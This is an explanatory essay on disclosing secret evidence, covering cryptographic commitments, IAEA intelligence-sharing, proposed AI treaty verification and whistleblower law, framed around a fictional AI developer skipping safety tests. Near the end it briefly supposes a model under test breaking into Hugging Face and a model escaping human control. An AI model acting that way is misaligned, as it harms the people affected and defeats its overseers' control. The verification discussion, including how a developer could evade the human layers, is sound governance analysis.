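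This approach delayed the project somewhat, but Hizballah learned from the map that Israel had penetrated it. Selective release depends on a supply of new evidence, because whatever the holder keeps back may go out of date once the other side reacts. Israel had an intelligence service to find the next sites. If the woman published one sentence from the memo, the rest would still be true a week later, but by then Larkfield might have run the tests, rewritten its framework or deleted the records she hoped a regulator would find.

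### All of it to chosen recipients

On 22 October 1962, before Kennedy announced what the U-2 had found, American envoys and CIA officers took the photographs to the leaders of Britain, France, West Germany and Canada. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, looked at them for a few seconds. President de Gaulle of France said he didn't need to see them, because Kennedy would not have sent such an eminent envoy to misinform him.

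Kent concludes that the leaders relied more on the people who brought the evidence than on the evidence itself. They had little choice, because a missile site looked to an untrained viewer like some tanks and trucks in a field. Only specialist interpreters could identify the objects. In the declassified version of Kent's article, a censor has removed nine lines immediately after he says that the interpreters could do this.

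The public was harder to persuade. The next morning most British newspapers doubted Kennedy's claim, and that evening the American embassy in London gave them photographs with the locations removed. Fidel Castro had unintentionally confirmed how the pictures were taken by complaining of American planes over Cuba. André Fontaine, a sceptical writer at Le Monde in Paris, told Kent that he was prepared to believe the pictures because of that complaint.

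Meanwhile, Kent had instructions to let French journalists look at the photographs but not copy them. These precautions were useless because the embassy in London had released the whole set the night before his briefing. That morning, he saw one of the photographs on the front page of a newspaper. A Paris paper had printed another that he wasn't even allowed to show.

Such accidents become more likely with more recipients. If each recipient has a 5 per cent chance of leaking, independently of the others, four recipients will keep a secret 81 per cent of the time, but thirty, the number of NATO members at the start of 2022, will keep it only 21 per cent of the time.

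#### Ukraine, 2021 and 2022

The Biden administration shared an unusual amount of secret intelligence with both allies and the public before Russia invaded Ukraine. It let officials from several agencies examine each item before release, in case it gave away a source. According to Taipei Times' *THE PHONE CALL* (2026), a reprinted Guardian investigation based on more than 100 interviews, a European official complained of receiving classified briefings and then reading the same information in the New York Times a few hours later.

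Britain saw most of what the Americans had collected, had its own sources as well, and agreed that an invasion was likely. The French and German intelligence services thought the troops were a bluff. They often received the most sensitive intelligence with its origin obscured. One European foreign minister recalled being told to take the Americans' word for it, but the minister had believed them about Iraq in 2003 and wasn't inclined to do so again.

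France and Germany might not have been convinced even if they had seen all the intelligence and its sources. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says that Washington didn't hold back anything that would have made the difference. The French ambassador in Kyiv said that both sides had the same information about the troops but disagreed about what Putin was thinking. Many Europeans thought that the Russian force was too small to succeed and that Putin would realise this. They were arguably right that the force was too small and wrong that Putin would realise it.

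The main warning proved correct when Russia attacked in February 2022, although the CIA and MI6 had wrongly expected it to win quickly. Marleku (2025), in *Public intelligence as a strategic tool*, credits the disclosures with weakening Russian disinformation and strengthening the Western alliance, but notes that they did not prevent the invasion. Russian estimates obtained by a Western service put the share of Ukrainians who would resist at just 10 per cent, so Putin probably expected to gain far more from invading than he could lose from exposure.

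The warnings could also have damaged Washington's credibility. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* mentions the fear that repeated alarms would seem like crying wolf. If Putin had called off the attack because of the publicity, critics could have said the intelligence was wrong, and the next warning would have been harder to believe.

#### Letting someone else vouch for it

A recipient who has seen the evidence can vouch for it without publishing it. States do something similar when they give closed briefings to the UN's nuclear agency. If the woman showed the memo to a retired judge, he could announce that he had read convincing evidence that Larkfield skipped its tests. The public would still get only a conclusion, but the judge would be risking his reputation on it.

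Larkfield would learn that somebody had shown the judge a document, so she would not be entirely safe. She would also lose some control, because the judge might publish after she had changed her mind. But the company could no longer end the threat of publication by frightening her into silence, which may matter more to her than control.

### A sealed commitment

Suppose she isn't ready to show the memo to anyone but fears that Larkfield will later accuse her of forging it. She can protect herself by publishing a cryptographic commitment, which works rather like a sealed, dated envelope that nobody can open without her help.

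The method uses a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any file into a number of a set length. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. For the text "abc", the result begins with ba7816bf. Anyone who repeats the calculation on the same file gets the same number, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the number to the file, or to find two files that give the same number.

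She would proceed as follows:

1. She has her computer generate a random value, R, of 256 bits.
2. She joins R to the file containing the memo, M, and calculates the commitment, C = SHA-256(R followed by M).
3. She publishes C anonymously in a place that she can't backdate, such as the small advertisements of a newspaper.
4. She keeps R and an exact copy of M secret, perhaps with a lawyer.
5. When she wants to reveal the memo, she releases R and M. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the C in the old newspaper.

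The random value matters because Larkfield has the memo too. If she had published the hash of M alone, the company could have hashed every document on its servers, found the one that matched, and learned what had leaked. It could also have guessed the contents of a short file it didn't have. For example, if she had committed only to a date on which Larkfield should have run the tests, the company could have tried all 365 dates in a year almost instantly. With R included, it would have to try about 10^77 random values for each document. At a billion billion attempts a second, that would take far longer than the age of the universe.

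When she opens the commitment, she proves that the file existed by the day the newspaper appeared and that she has not altered it since. If Larkfield announced in March that the tests had gone well, and she then opened a February commitment, the company couldn't say she had invented the memo in response.

She would not have proved that the memo is true, or even that Larkfield wrote it, because she could have forged it in January. A dishonest person could also publish commitments to ten contradictory memos and later open only the one that fitted events. She could tell the judge beforehand that she had made only one commitment, but people would have to trust her about that.

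A commitment protects the source well while it remains sealed, and she keeps all her evidence. But it does almost nothing for her credibility in the meantime. Larkfield can't tell whether the 64 characters are the hash of real evidence or of an unrelated file, so the company has no more reason to fear her than before. The commitment gives her leverage only if she combines it with something else, such as the name of the test package or the judge's statement that he has seen the contents.

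The foreign service could use a more elaborate version, called a Merkle tree, for its power readings. Larkfield's run lasts 145 days, or 3,480 hours. The service could commit separately to each hour's reading, hash the commitments together in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until a single number remained, which it would publish. It could later reveal one hour's reading, with its random value and 12 of the intermediate hashes, and anyone could confirm that the reading belonged to the original set. The other 3,479 readings would stay secret. The service couldn't invent a suitable reading after hearing Larkfield's defence, although it could still pick the hour that looked worst.

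### Proving a fact without showing the file

Sometimes even one reading would give away too much, because it might show how precise the sensor is. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone convince others that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

For example, a colour-blind man has two balls, one red and one green, and thinks they are identical. A woman who can see the colours wants to convince him that the balls differ, without telling him which is which. He hides the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to her again. She tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers in a row, he is convinced that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which is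 red.

Computers can do the equivalent for statements about files. Larkfield's run will use about 487 gigawatt-hours of electricity. If the company claimed that its data centre had been nearly idle, the service could prove that the readings behind its published number added up to more than 400 gigawatt-hours, without revealing any of them.

But the proof would show only that the numbers in the file add up as claimed. The service could have made them up. To rule that out, something has to authenticate the data at its source. A meter could digitally sign each reading with a secret key stored inside it, and anyone with the matching public key could check that the reading came from that meter. The service could then prove both that the readings exceeded the total and that they carried valid signatures.

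This works well for a meter that Larkfield and an inspector have installed together. It's much less useful for a hidden sensor, because the foreign service made it and holds its key. A valid signature would show only that the service vouches for its own readings, which everybody already knew. Evidence collected in secret rarely comes with a signature that the accused party has agreed to trust.

E-mail is a partial exception. Many companies' mail servers automatically sign outgoing messages so that other servers can detect forgeries. If the head of training had e-mailed the memo and Larkfield's server had signed it, the woman could prove that a genuine message from Larkfield contained a particular sentence, without revealing the rest of the message or who received it.

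She would still have to decide which sentence to prove. If she chose the head of training's admission that the tests never took place, Larkfield would know that one of the memo's six readers had supplied it, however well the proof concealed the file. She could also use a ring signature, which would convince outsiders that a statement came from one of the project's 400 staff without showing which one, provided that they all had signing keys. But if she signed the same admission this way, Larkfield could still narrow the suspects to the six readers.

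## Giving evidence in confidence to an international body

The foreign service watching Larkfield has readings that might persuade other governments, but it cannot show them without exposing the sensor. An international body could receive the readings in secret, check them and announce only its conclusion. No existing body does this for AI. The closest model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation in the UN system that inspects nuclear sites and has used secret intelligence from governments since the early 1990s.

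### The disclosure dilemma

Carnegie and Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that a government deciding whether to reveal a violation weighs an incrimination benefit against an adaptation cost. The incrimination benefit is what it gains when evidence shows that a rival broke a rule, or clears the government or a friend. The adaptation cost is what it loses when others change their behaviour because of what it revealed. A disclosure dilemma exists only if both are substantial. The service would lose little by publishing its readings if Larkfield couldn't hide its power use, and would have no reason to publish them if the service's government didn't mind what Larkfield was doing.

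During the wars in Yugoslavia in the 1990s, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves. The photographs showed Serbian leaders what others could see, and they had the graves dug up and the evidence scattered. The United States had helped to set up and fund a war crimes tribunal, but at first refused to give it intelligence that linked senior leaders to the atrocities. The tribunal then changed its procedures, holding more hearings in closed session and using intelligence as lead evidence, which prosecutors followed to other evidence that they could show in court. American intelligence given on these terms helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president.

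A government could instead confide in its allies, but the governments it trusts are often not the ones it has to persuade, as Carnegie and Carson point out in a draft chapter of the same book. The United States might show raw intelligence to Britain and Australia, yet need the votes of Ghana and Estonia on the IAEA's Board of Governors.

They propose that an international body act as a kind of bank vault, in three steps:

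1. It receives the evidence and protects it. This takes rules for classifying documents, safes and separate computers, a short list of staff who may see each item, and penalties for those who leak.
2. Its own experts check the evidence against other sources. If the body has inspectors, it can send them to look.
3. It publishes its conclusion, along with any new evidence that its inspectors found, and keeps the original details secret.

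The vault doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the foreign service would gain 10 if the world believed its readings and lose 30 if Larkfield learned of the sensor. Publishing would leave it 20 worse off, so it stays silent. Now suppose that a body's conclusion would bring 80 per cent of the benefit, and that the body has a 20 per cent chance of leaking. The service expects to gain 8 and lose 6, so it shares the readings. More generally, if I is the incrimination benefit, A the adaptation cost, v the share of the benefit that the body's conclusion delivers and f the chance of a leak, the service shares when:

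vI > fA

Here it would share at any f below 27 per cent. Carnegie and Carson's interviews suggest that leaks from such bodies are rare, particularly from small ones with a narrow job. One official admitted that members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems, but he still thought the arrangement useful because it kept the information from everybody else. That would be of little use to the foreign service if the United States, where Larkfield trains its model, were one of those states.

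The accused may also need to give evidence in confidence. In 1998 Brazil complained that Canada was unfairly subsidising its aircraft makers. Canada had commercial records that might have helped to clear it, but withheld many of them. Larkfield might likewise be able to prove that it ran a different test, but only by revealing how its model works, which it would be unlikely to do publicly.

An international body has to depend largely on the intelligence governments choose to give it. The Washington Institute's *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* (2009) proposed giving the IAEA a full intelligence office of its own, but Carnegie and Carson think governments will rarely agree to this, since each would be paying for a spy service that could be used against it.

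### Did better protection bring in more evidence?

In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Carnegie and Carson tested the theory on the IAEA. They collected new data on when governments had given the agency intelligence, and analysed every case of nuclear proliferation they could identify. Their replication data draw on documents from the CIA, the IAEA and several historical archives. After the agency began protecting intelligence better, governments shared more of it and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities.

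Both results fit the theory's predictions, but much else changed at the agency in the same years. For two decades, its inspectors had concentrated on the nuclear material and sites that governments declared. The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 exposed the flaw in this approach, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*. In 1992 the Board reaffirmed the agency's right to make special inspections, which can reach places a government has not declared. Diamond's *IAEA Approves '93+2' Protocol; Awaits Adoption by Member-States* reports that in 1997 the Board approved a model agreement that gave inspectors more information and access, the first major expansion of their powers in 25 years.

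A tip is worth more to an agency that can act on it. In the example above, suppose the chance of a leak stays at 30 per cent, which is too high for the service to share when v is 0.8. If new inspection powers raise v to 1, the service will start sharing, even though its secrets are no safer. A comparison of the years before and after the reforms therefore can't easily separate the effect of stronger powers from the effect of better protection for secrets.

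The end of the Cold War is another difficulty. Carnegie and Carson say it created the political room for reform at the IAEA, and it may also have made some governments less interested in nuclear weapons, which would have reduced the number of suspected sites whatever the agency did with its secrets. The data are limited too, because archives record only the sharing that somebody wrote down and later released. The number of suspected sites could also fall because governments had become better at hiding them. But more intelligence should normally lead to more suspicions, so a fall while sharing increased is somewhat more impressive.

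The comparisons with other organisations help a little, because those organisations changed their rules for different reasons. The World Trade Organization received more sensitive business information after it improved its protection of that information. The body that settles disputes over foreign investment weakened its confidentiality rules after leaks and a crisis of legitimacy. If sharing rises when protection improves and falls when it weakens, the end of the Cold War is less likely to explain all of the change.

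Governments would withhold some evidence even from an international body that protected sources perfectly. In their draft chapter, Carnegie and Carson say the United States did not publicise what it knew about Pakistan's weapons programme in 1978 because it was protecting its sources. In their study of hidden violations, they attributed American silence about Pakistan to the fear that other countries would follow Pakistan's example. Both motives may have been present, but confidentiality helps only with the first, because a government that wants to keep a violation hidden has no reason to tell a body that will announce it.

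### What spies and inspectors can each do

Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that intelligence agencies and international inspectors need each other. Intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of cheating because they can look anywhere without permission. Inspectors can visit the site to confirm or disprove the suspicion, and governments accept their presence because they consider inspectors legitimate. Acton thinks sharing intelligence is risky for both sides but essential. Arms control agreements generally permit it, though it remains controversial.

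Inspectors depend on tips more than one might expect. In a study of North Korea, Acton (2009) used probability to analyse the search for a secret enrichment plant, and concluded that a right to inspect undeclared sites may be of little use without detailed intelligence about where to go. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a country has a hidden plant, which could be in any of 1,000 buildings. If inspectors visit 20 and find nothing, the probability of a hidden plant falls only to 49.5 per cent. If intelligence had shown that the plant, if there was one, had an 80 per cent chance of being in those 20 buildings, finding nothing would have reduced the probability to 17 per cent.

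Intelligence makes inspectors more likely to find a violation if there is one, so it is more reassuring when they find nothing. An innocent government might welcome a well-informed inspector for this reason, though few governments say they do.

### North Korea: pictures behind closed doors

The IAEA's inspections in North Korea in 1992 had already given it reason to be suspicious. Inspectors had wiped the inside of glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which technicians handle radioactive material, and found particles that didn't match what North Korea had declared. According to the Acronym Institute, American satellite pictures also showed what appeared to be a two-storey building reduced to one storey. The agency suspected that North Korea had buried the lower floor to hide nuclear waste.

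In February 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency showed its Board American intelligence pictures of North Korea in a closed session. Governments that would never have received them directly from the United States could look at them and ask questions. The Board backed the agency's request for a special inspection. North Korea refused, complaining among other things that the agency was using intelligence from a hostile power, and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

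The showing moved the Board without a public release, as Carnegie and Carson's theory predicts. It probably would have achieved less without the swipes. A building that loses a storey might have an innocent explanation, and the agency had collected the particles itself, so nobody could attribute them to the CIA. But the showing did not get an inspector into the building. Even when an international body persuades its members, it may have no way to force the accused to grant access.

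### Iran: accusations without copies

In 2005 the United States began showing the IAEA documents about Iranian work on high explosives and on a missile warhead that might have carried a nuclear weapon. Iran called them forgeries. In its May 2008 report to its Board, the agency said it had received much of the information only in electronic form and was not authorised to give Iran copies. It had seen some of the documents but did not possess them. Iran said it couldn't be expected to answer documents it wasn't allowed to have.

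Iran was not a neutral judge of what it needed, but the agency partly agreed. In August 2009 the agency told the Board that the supplying states' restrictions on sharing the information were making detailed discussions with Iran harder, and it asked those states to let it share more.

The agency eventually reduced its dependence on the disputed files. By November 2011 it said that more than ten governments had given it information, which it had compared with interviews, satellite images and its own findings. In December 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued until 2009. Using information from so many governments also made each one somewhat harder to identify as a source, but the process took a decade.

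Israel did the opposite in April 2018, when its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, displayed files from a secret Iranian archive at a televised press conference. President Trump was due to decide twelve days later whether to stay in the nuclear deal with Iran. In an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2018), Acton said that the IAEA should investigate whether the documents were genuine and question Iran about them. He added that Netanyahu had practically acknowledged wanting Trump to leave the deal. Trump left it eight days after the press conference. Netanyahu did not need the agency's opinion, and the agency could not have checked the files in that time.

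### Syria: evidence after the bombs

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building near Dair Alzour in the Syrian desert. The United States had concluded that the building was a nearly finished nuclear reactor, but didn't brief the IAEA until April 2008, when it also made its case publicly. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, protested that the agency should have been told in time to establish the facts, and criticised Israel for bombing first.

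By the time inspectors reached the site in June 2008, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up another building. The inspectors still found particles of processed uranium, which Syria blamed on Israeli missiles. The agency did not conclude until May 2011 that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

By 2007 the agency had years of experience in handling intelligence, so a lack of secure storage can't fully explain the delay. American officials said at the time that they had feared publicity would provoke Syria to retaliate. Israel also wanted the reactor destroyed, which an inspection would not have guaranteed. Even when a confidential channel is available, whoever holds the evidence may prefer another option.

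### Iraq: inspectors who brought something back

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Governments lent it most of its experts, and several intelligence services helped it. Iraq repeatedly accused the inspectors of spying. In January 1999, American newspapers reported, citing US officials, that American spies had worked under cover on the inspection teams and that the US government had used the inspectors' operations to eavesdrop on Iraq for its own purposes.

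UNSCOM's inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, hours before American and British air strikes, but the reports made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. A year later, the Security Council replaced it with a new commission, whose staff were UN employees. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that intelligence should pass only from governments to inspectors. Inspectors didn't enter Iraq again until November 2002.

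Under Blix's rule, an intelligence agency gets nothing back for its tips, so it can't tell whether they were useful and may stop sending them. Still, inspectors work only where a government lets them in, and any government would be reluctant to admit people who report to its enemy. It would be even more reluctant to admit AI inspectors, because an inspector who sees how a laboratory trains its model could leave with information of enormous commercial and military value.

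### Objections to secret evidence

Carnegie and Carson accept that the governments best able to spy will have the most influence over what the body investigates. They describe how a government can supply evidence about its rivals and withhold evidence about its friends, and the body won't know what it hasn't received. Russia was among those who worried about this at the IAEA, whose files on each country may include intelligence from other governments. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Plan for IAEA Safeguards* (2012) urged supporters of the agency's reforms to settle Russia's concerns.

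Carnegie and Carson reply that a reputation for analysing evidence fairly is different from a reputation for receiving a balanced supply of it. That's true, but only partly reassuring. If police honestly investigate every tip but receive tips about only one street, most of the people they arrest will live there. A second supplier with different enemies, and some routine inspections that don't depend on tips, are better protection against this bias.

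Somebody might also plant false evidence. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency compared their form, contents and signatures with those of genuine correspondence, and ElBaradei told the Security Council in March 2003 that the documents were not authentic. The agency could discover this only because it had the documents themselves, not just Washington's conclusion.

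In a less clear case from 2012, the Associated Press published a leaked graph, said to be Iranian, of calculations about a nuclear explosion. Physicists soon noticed that its figures were inconsistent, which could have meant that it was forged or that its Iranian author was careless. Foreign Policy (2012) argued that the graph added nothing to the case against Iran, because outsiders knew too little about where it came from. *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation* warns that false material can also compromise analysis based on open sources such as scientific papers. A secret forgery is more dangerous in one respect, because fewer people get the chance to spot it.

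The accused has the best reason to look for mistakes in the evidence, but can't do so if the evidence is kept from it. Suppose the foreign service told an international body that Larkfield had drawn 140 megawatts, when half of that went to the factory next door. Larkfield could correct the error at once if it saw the readings. If it heard only the accusation that it was training a very large model, it could do little except deny it.

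The best answer to this objection is to use intelligence as a lead. If inspectors follow a secret tip to a building and take a sample, they can show the accused the result, and the tip no longer matters much. If there is nothing to sample, the body could ask the supplier to approve a summary that gives the accused enough to answer. It could also appoint someone to challenge the evidence on the accused's behalf, as British courts do in some security cases. These lawyers, called special advocates, may see the secret evidence but generally can't discuss it with the person they represent. Neither a summary nor an advocate would fully replace seeing the evidence. A body that had to rely on them should probably make findings only when other evidence points the same way, and treat a secret file alone as a reason to inspect.

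### Two plans for AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that gives intelligence gathering a central role. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that thinks superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction. The treaty would forbid training with more than 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A council led by the United States and China would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the checks.

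To find hidden chips, member states would combine their intelligence with police work, purchase records, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (short-notice inspections that one member can demand of another). The draft also supports independent checking by the United States and China, on the assumption that neither will trust the other.

This rule would make the foreign service's evidence much more useful, because a crude measurement would settle a question that now depends on a memo. The service's lowest estimate for Larkfield's run is 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 250 times the limit. Larkfield could still say that its chips were answering customers' queries, but to be within the limit, it would have to show that at least 99.6 per cent of the computing wasn't training.

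The limit of 16 chips would be much harder to enforce. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would draw about 22 kilowatts, roughly one 450th of the smallest load that satellites can reliably find, so evidence about them would have to come from purchase records or from people. Scher, writing about how to verify restrictions on research, suggests anonymous reporting channels, rewards modelled on an American financial regulator's programme that has paid over $2 billion since 2010, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. He also suggests interviews with researchers, which the researcher's own government might oversee to prevent misconduct. If that government was running the secret project, a nervous researcher would not want its official in the room.

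Scher proposes that search warrants come from an international judge appointed with the host country's consent. As a precedent for challenge inspections, he cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members have no right to refuse one. No member has demanded one in nearly thirty years, so the precedent gives little idea of how such an inspection would work at a laboratory. Members may have found it easier to ask questions privately, or they may have been unwilling to show the information behind their suspicions.

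Baker and colleagues rely more heavily on machines. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect a violation by itself:

- security features inside AI chips, which record what the chips do
- devices on the cables between chips, which check the data passing through
- sensors that measure, for example, power use, so that inspectors can compare it with the work declared
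- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The sensors would openly gather the evidence that the foreign service now gathers in secret, so publishing a reading would not expose a source. Whistleblowers would report confidentially, and only on violations of the agreement. Baker and colleagues also suggest treating a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, which would have given the IAEA's Board a simpler case against North Korea.

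Much of the technology doesn't exist yet, however, and they expect that states could get round the chip and cable layers until research advances considerably. The three layers that depend on people could start sooner. If each of the six layers independently had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they would catch 98 per cent of violations, and the three human layers alone would catch 88 per cent. But the human layers are unlikely to fail independently. A developer that confined a secret to six loyal people would defeat the whistleblower programme, the interviews and probably the spies at the same time, so the true figure for those three layers might be nearer 50 per cent.

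### What AI lacks

The most obvious obstacle is that no international body exists to receive the evidence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues concede that there is not yet the political will for their agreement, and the channel that the United States and China set up in September 2026 only links the two governments and has no staff of its own to check a claim. Carnegie and Carson argue that even an organisation without inspectors or courts can turn a biased government's claim into a credible finding, provided it has experts and can keep a secret. A dozen engineers with secure storage could test the foreign service's estimate against purchase records and satellite images. It would take them longer to earn a reputation for discretion, and no intelligence service would want to be the first to trust them with its evidence.

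They would also need a rule to apply. The IAEA compares what it finds with what a government has declared, and a mismatch matters even if nobody can yet prove an attempt to build a bomb. No government has to declare its country's training runs to an international body, so there is no declaration for Larkfield's power use to contradict.

Another difference is that nuclear material leaves physical traces that are hard to remove. Syria had nine months to clean its site, and inspectors still found uranium. Larkfield could delete its computing logs in an afternoon, and tests that never took place leave nothing for inspectors to sample. A body for AI would need developers to keep records they couldn't alter, starting before anyone complained.

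In AI, the two countries with the most to report, the United States and China, are also the two most likely to be accused. The IAEA mostly avoided this problem because the treaty it helps to enforce lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, including those with the most powerful intelligence services, and they could report on others without facing the same inspections. By Carnegie and Carson's reasoning, Washington would not report Larkfield, so if the United States and China were the body's only members, an accusation against the American company would identify Beijing as the source. If twenty governments could plausibly have measured Larkfield's power use, and the body didn't say which one had, each would have some cover. But each new member might also have someone on its staff who leaks.

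The nuclear cases also moved slowly. The agency took three years to reach its conclusion about Syria and ten to finish its main investigation of Iran. Larkfield's training run ends in ten weeks, so even an investigation that began tomorrow would probably not finish before the model was in use.

The more immediate obstacle for the woman with the memo is that the IAEA's confidential channels were built largely for governments, and she is a private person holding her employer's document. If she gave it to a body whose staff included Chinese officials, Larkfield could accuse her of passing secrets to a foreign power, and prosecutors might take that seriously even if she had revealed only that the tests never happened. She would be safer going to an authority in her own country that has a duty to listen.

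## Reporting to a regulator: what the law protects and what the regulator can use

California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 and is the authority with a duty to listen. Before the woman at Larkfield sends anything, she needs to know whether the law will protect her if the company finds out, and whether the Attorney General can act on the memo without the company finding out. A legal channel can provide one without the other. For example, a statute might let her sue for her lost salary after Larkfield's lawyers have already learned her name through a court case.

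### Who is protected, and for telling whom

The table compares two Californian laws, the European Union's directive on whistleblowers and a bill before the US Congress.

| Law | Who is covered | Which concerns count | Who may receive them |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A breach of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk | The Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate |
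| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Any employee | A breach of any law or regulation | Government agencies, managers, and colleagues with authority to investigate |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, plus those who help them | A breach of the AI Act, or conduct that defeats its purpose | Internal channels, national authorities and EU bodies, and sometimes the public |
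| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former staff of AI companies | A breach of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers |

All four require only a reasonable belief, so an employee who turns out to be wrong can still be protected.

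SB 53 covers a member of Larkfield's safety team but probably not an engineer who keeps the chips running, even if that engineer has read the memo. For the law to protect a report about danger, the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the law as protecting safety disclosures only above that threshold. But employees can also report breaches of the law itself, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. The woman can show that Larkfield broke its published framework, which is a violation of SB 53, but she can't show that its model poses a catastrophic risk, because the tests that might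 have revealed this never took place.

For the same reason, section 1102.5, an older and more general law, should protect any of the memo's readers who work in California. It covers reports of breaches of any state statute, including SB 53.

Protection from retaliation depends on proving why the company acted. Sayidali and colleagues mention a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objection to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. Under SB 53, an employee has to show that reporting contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This helps, but an employee who reported anonymously may have to identify herself to claim the protection. Section 1102.5 reduces the problem by also covering employees whose employer believes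 they have reported or might report.

The EU directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, has had an online reporting tool since November 2025. A person who works with a developer can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it and reduce its dangers. Larkfield's run passed that figure within three days. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or $60 million for Larkfield, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

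However, the Act applies only if Larkfield intends to sell the model in the EU, and its lawyers could argue that the Act does not require those two tests at that point. The directive also applies through member states' national laws. One of the six who worked in Dublin could ask an Irish court for help, but the woman in California would struggle to enforce European protection against her employer.

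The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give American employees national whistleblower protections. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The original bill was still pending on November 5, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If neither version passes before the new Congress convenes in January, supporters will have to reintroduce the legislation.

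### Dangers that break no law

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. He believed refusing would cost him nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the law had offered him little protection.

That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower law didn't help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. A month later the Washington Post reported a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. It alleged that OpenAI's agreements had also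 required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators. SEC rules already prohibited agreements that impede people from reporting to the agency, but Kokotajlo wanted to warn the public, and he had no comparable right to do that.

SB 53 closes only part of this gap. It bars contracts that would stop covered employees from making the disclosures it protects, but it does not protect warnings to the public or reports of serious but lawful dangers below the catastrophic threshold. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would have protected a hypothetical OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model under test might break into Hugging Face and told a government body. The attack killed nobody, and to meet the threshold the employee would have needed reason to expect far more damage than it caused.

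The federal bill would protect a report of a "substantial and specific danger" even if the conduct was legal. Federal employees have worked under that standard for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues say courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The bill would still exclude some of the warnings in the previous sections, such as Jacob Coxon's, which concerned a substantial danger but not a specific one.

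Larkfield could also claim that the memo contains trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives a person immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If Larkfield had quietly dropped the tests from its framework in time, the woman might lose this immunity as well as her protection under section 1102.5.

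### What going public does to a legal claim

None of the three American laws in the table protects someone who gives the memo to a newspaper. Article 15 of the EU directive does under certain conditions. One is that the person has already reported to the authorities, and the authorities have not taken appropriate action in time, usually three months and sometimes six. Larkfield's run ends in ten weeks, so a reader of the memo who waited to meet this condition would go public too late to affect the run.

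The article also allows a person to publish immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may present an imminent or manifest danger to the public, such as a risk of irreversible damage. Another exception applies when the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for example because somebody may destroy the evidence. A model that might escape human control seems to pose a risk of irreversible damage, but a court may later decide that an employee who published on this basis did not have reasonable grounds for her belief.

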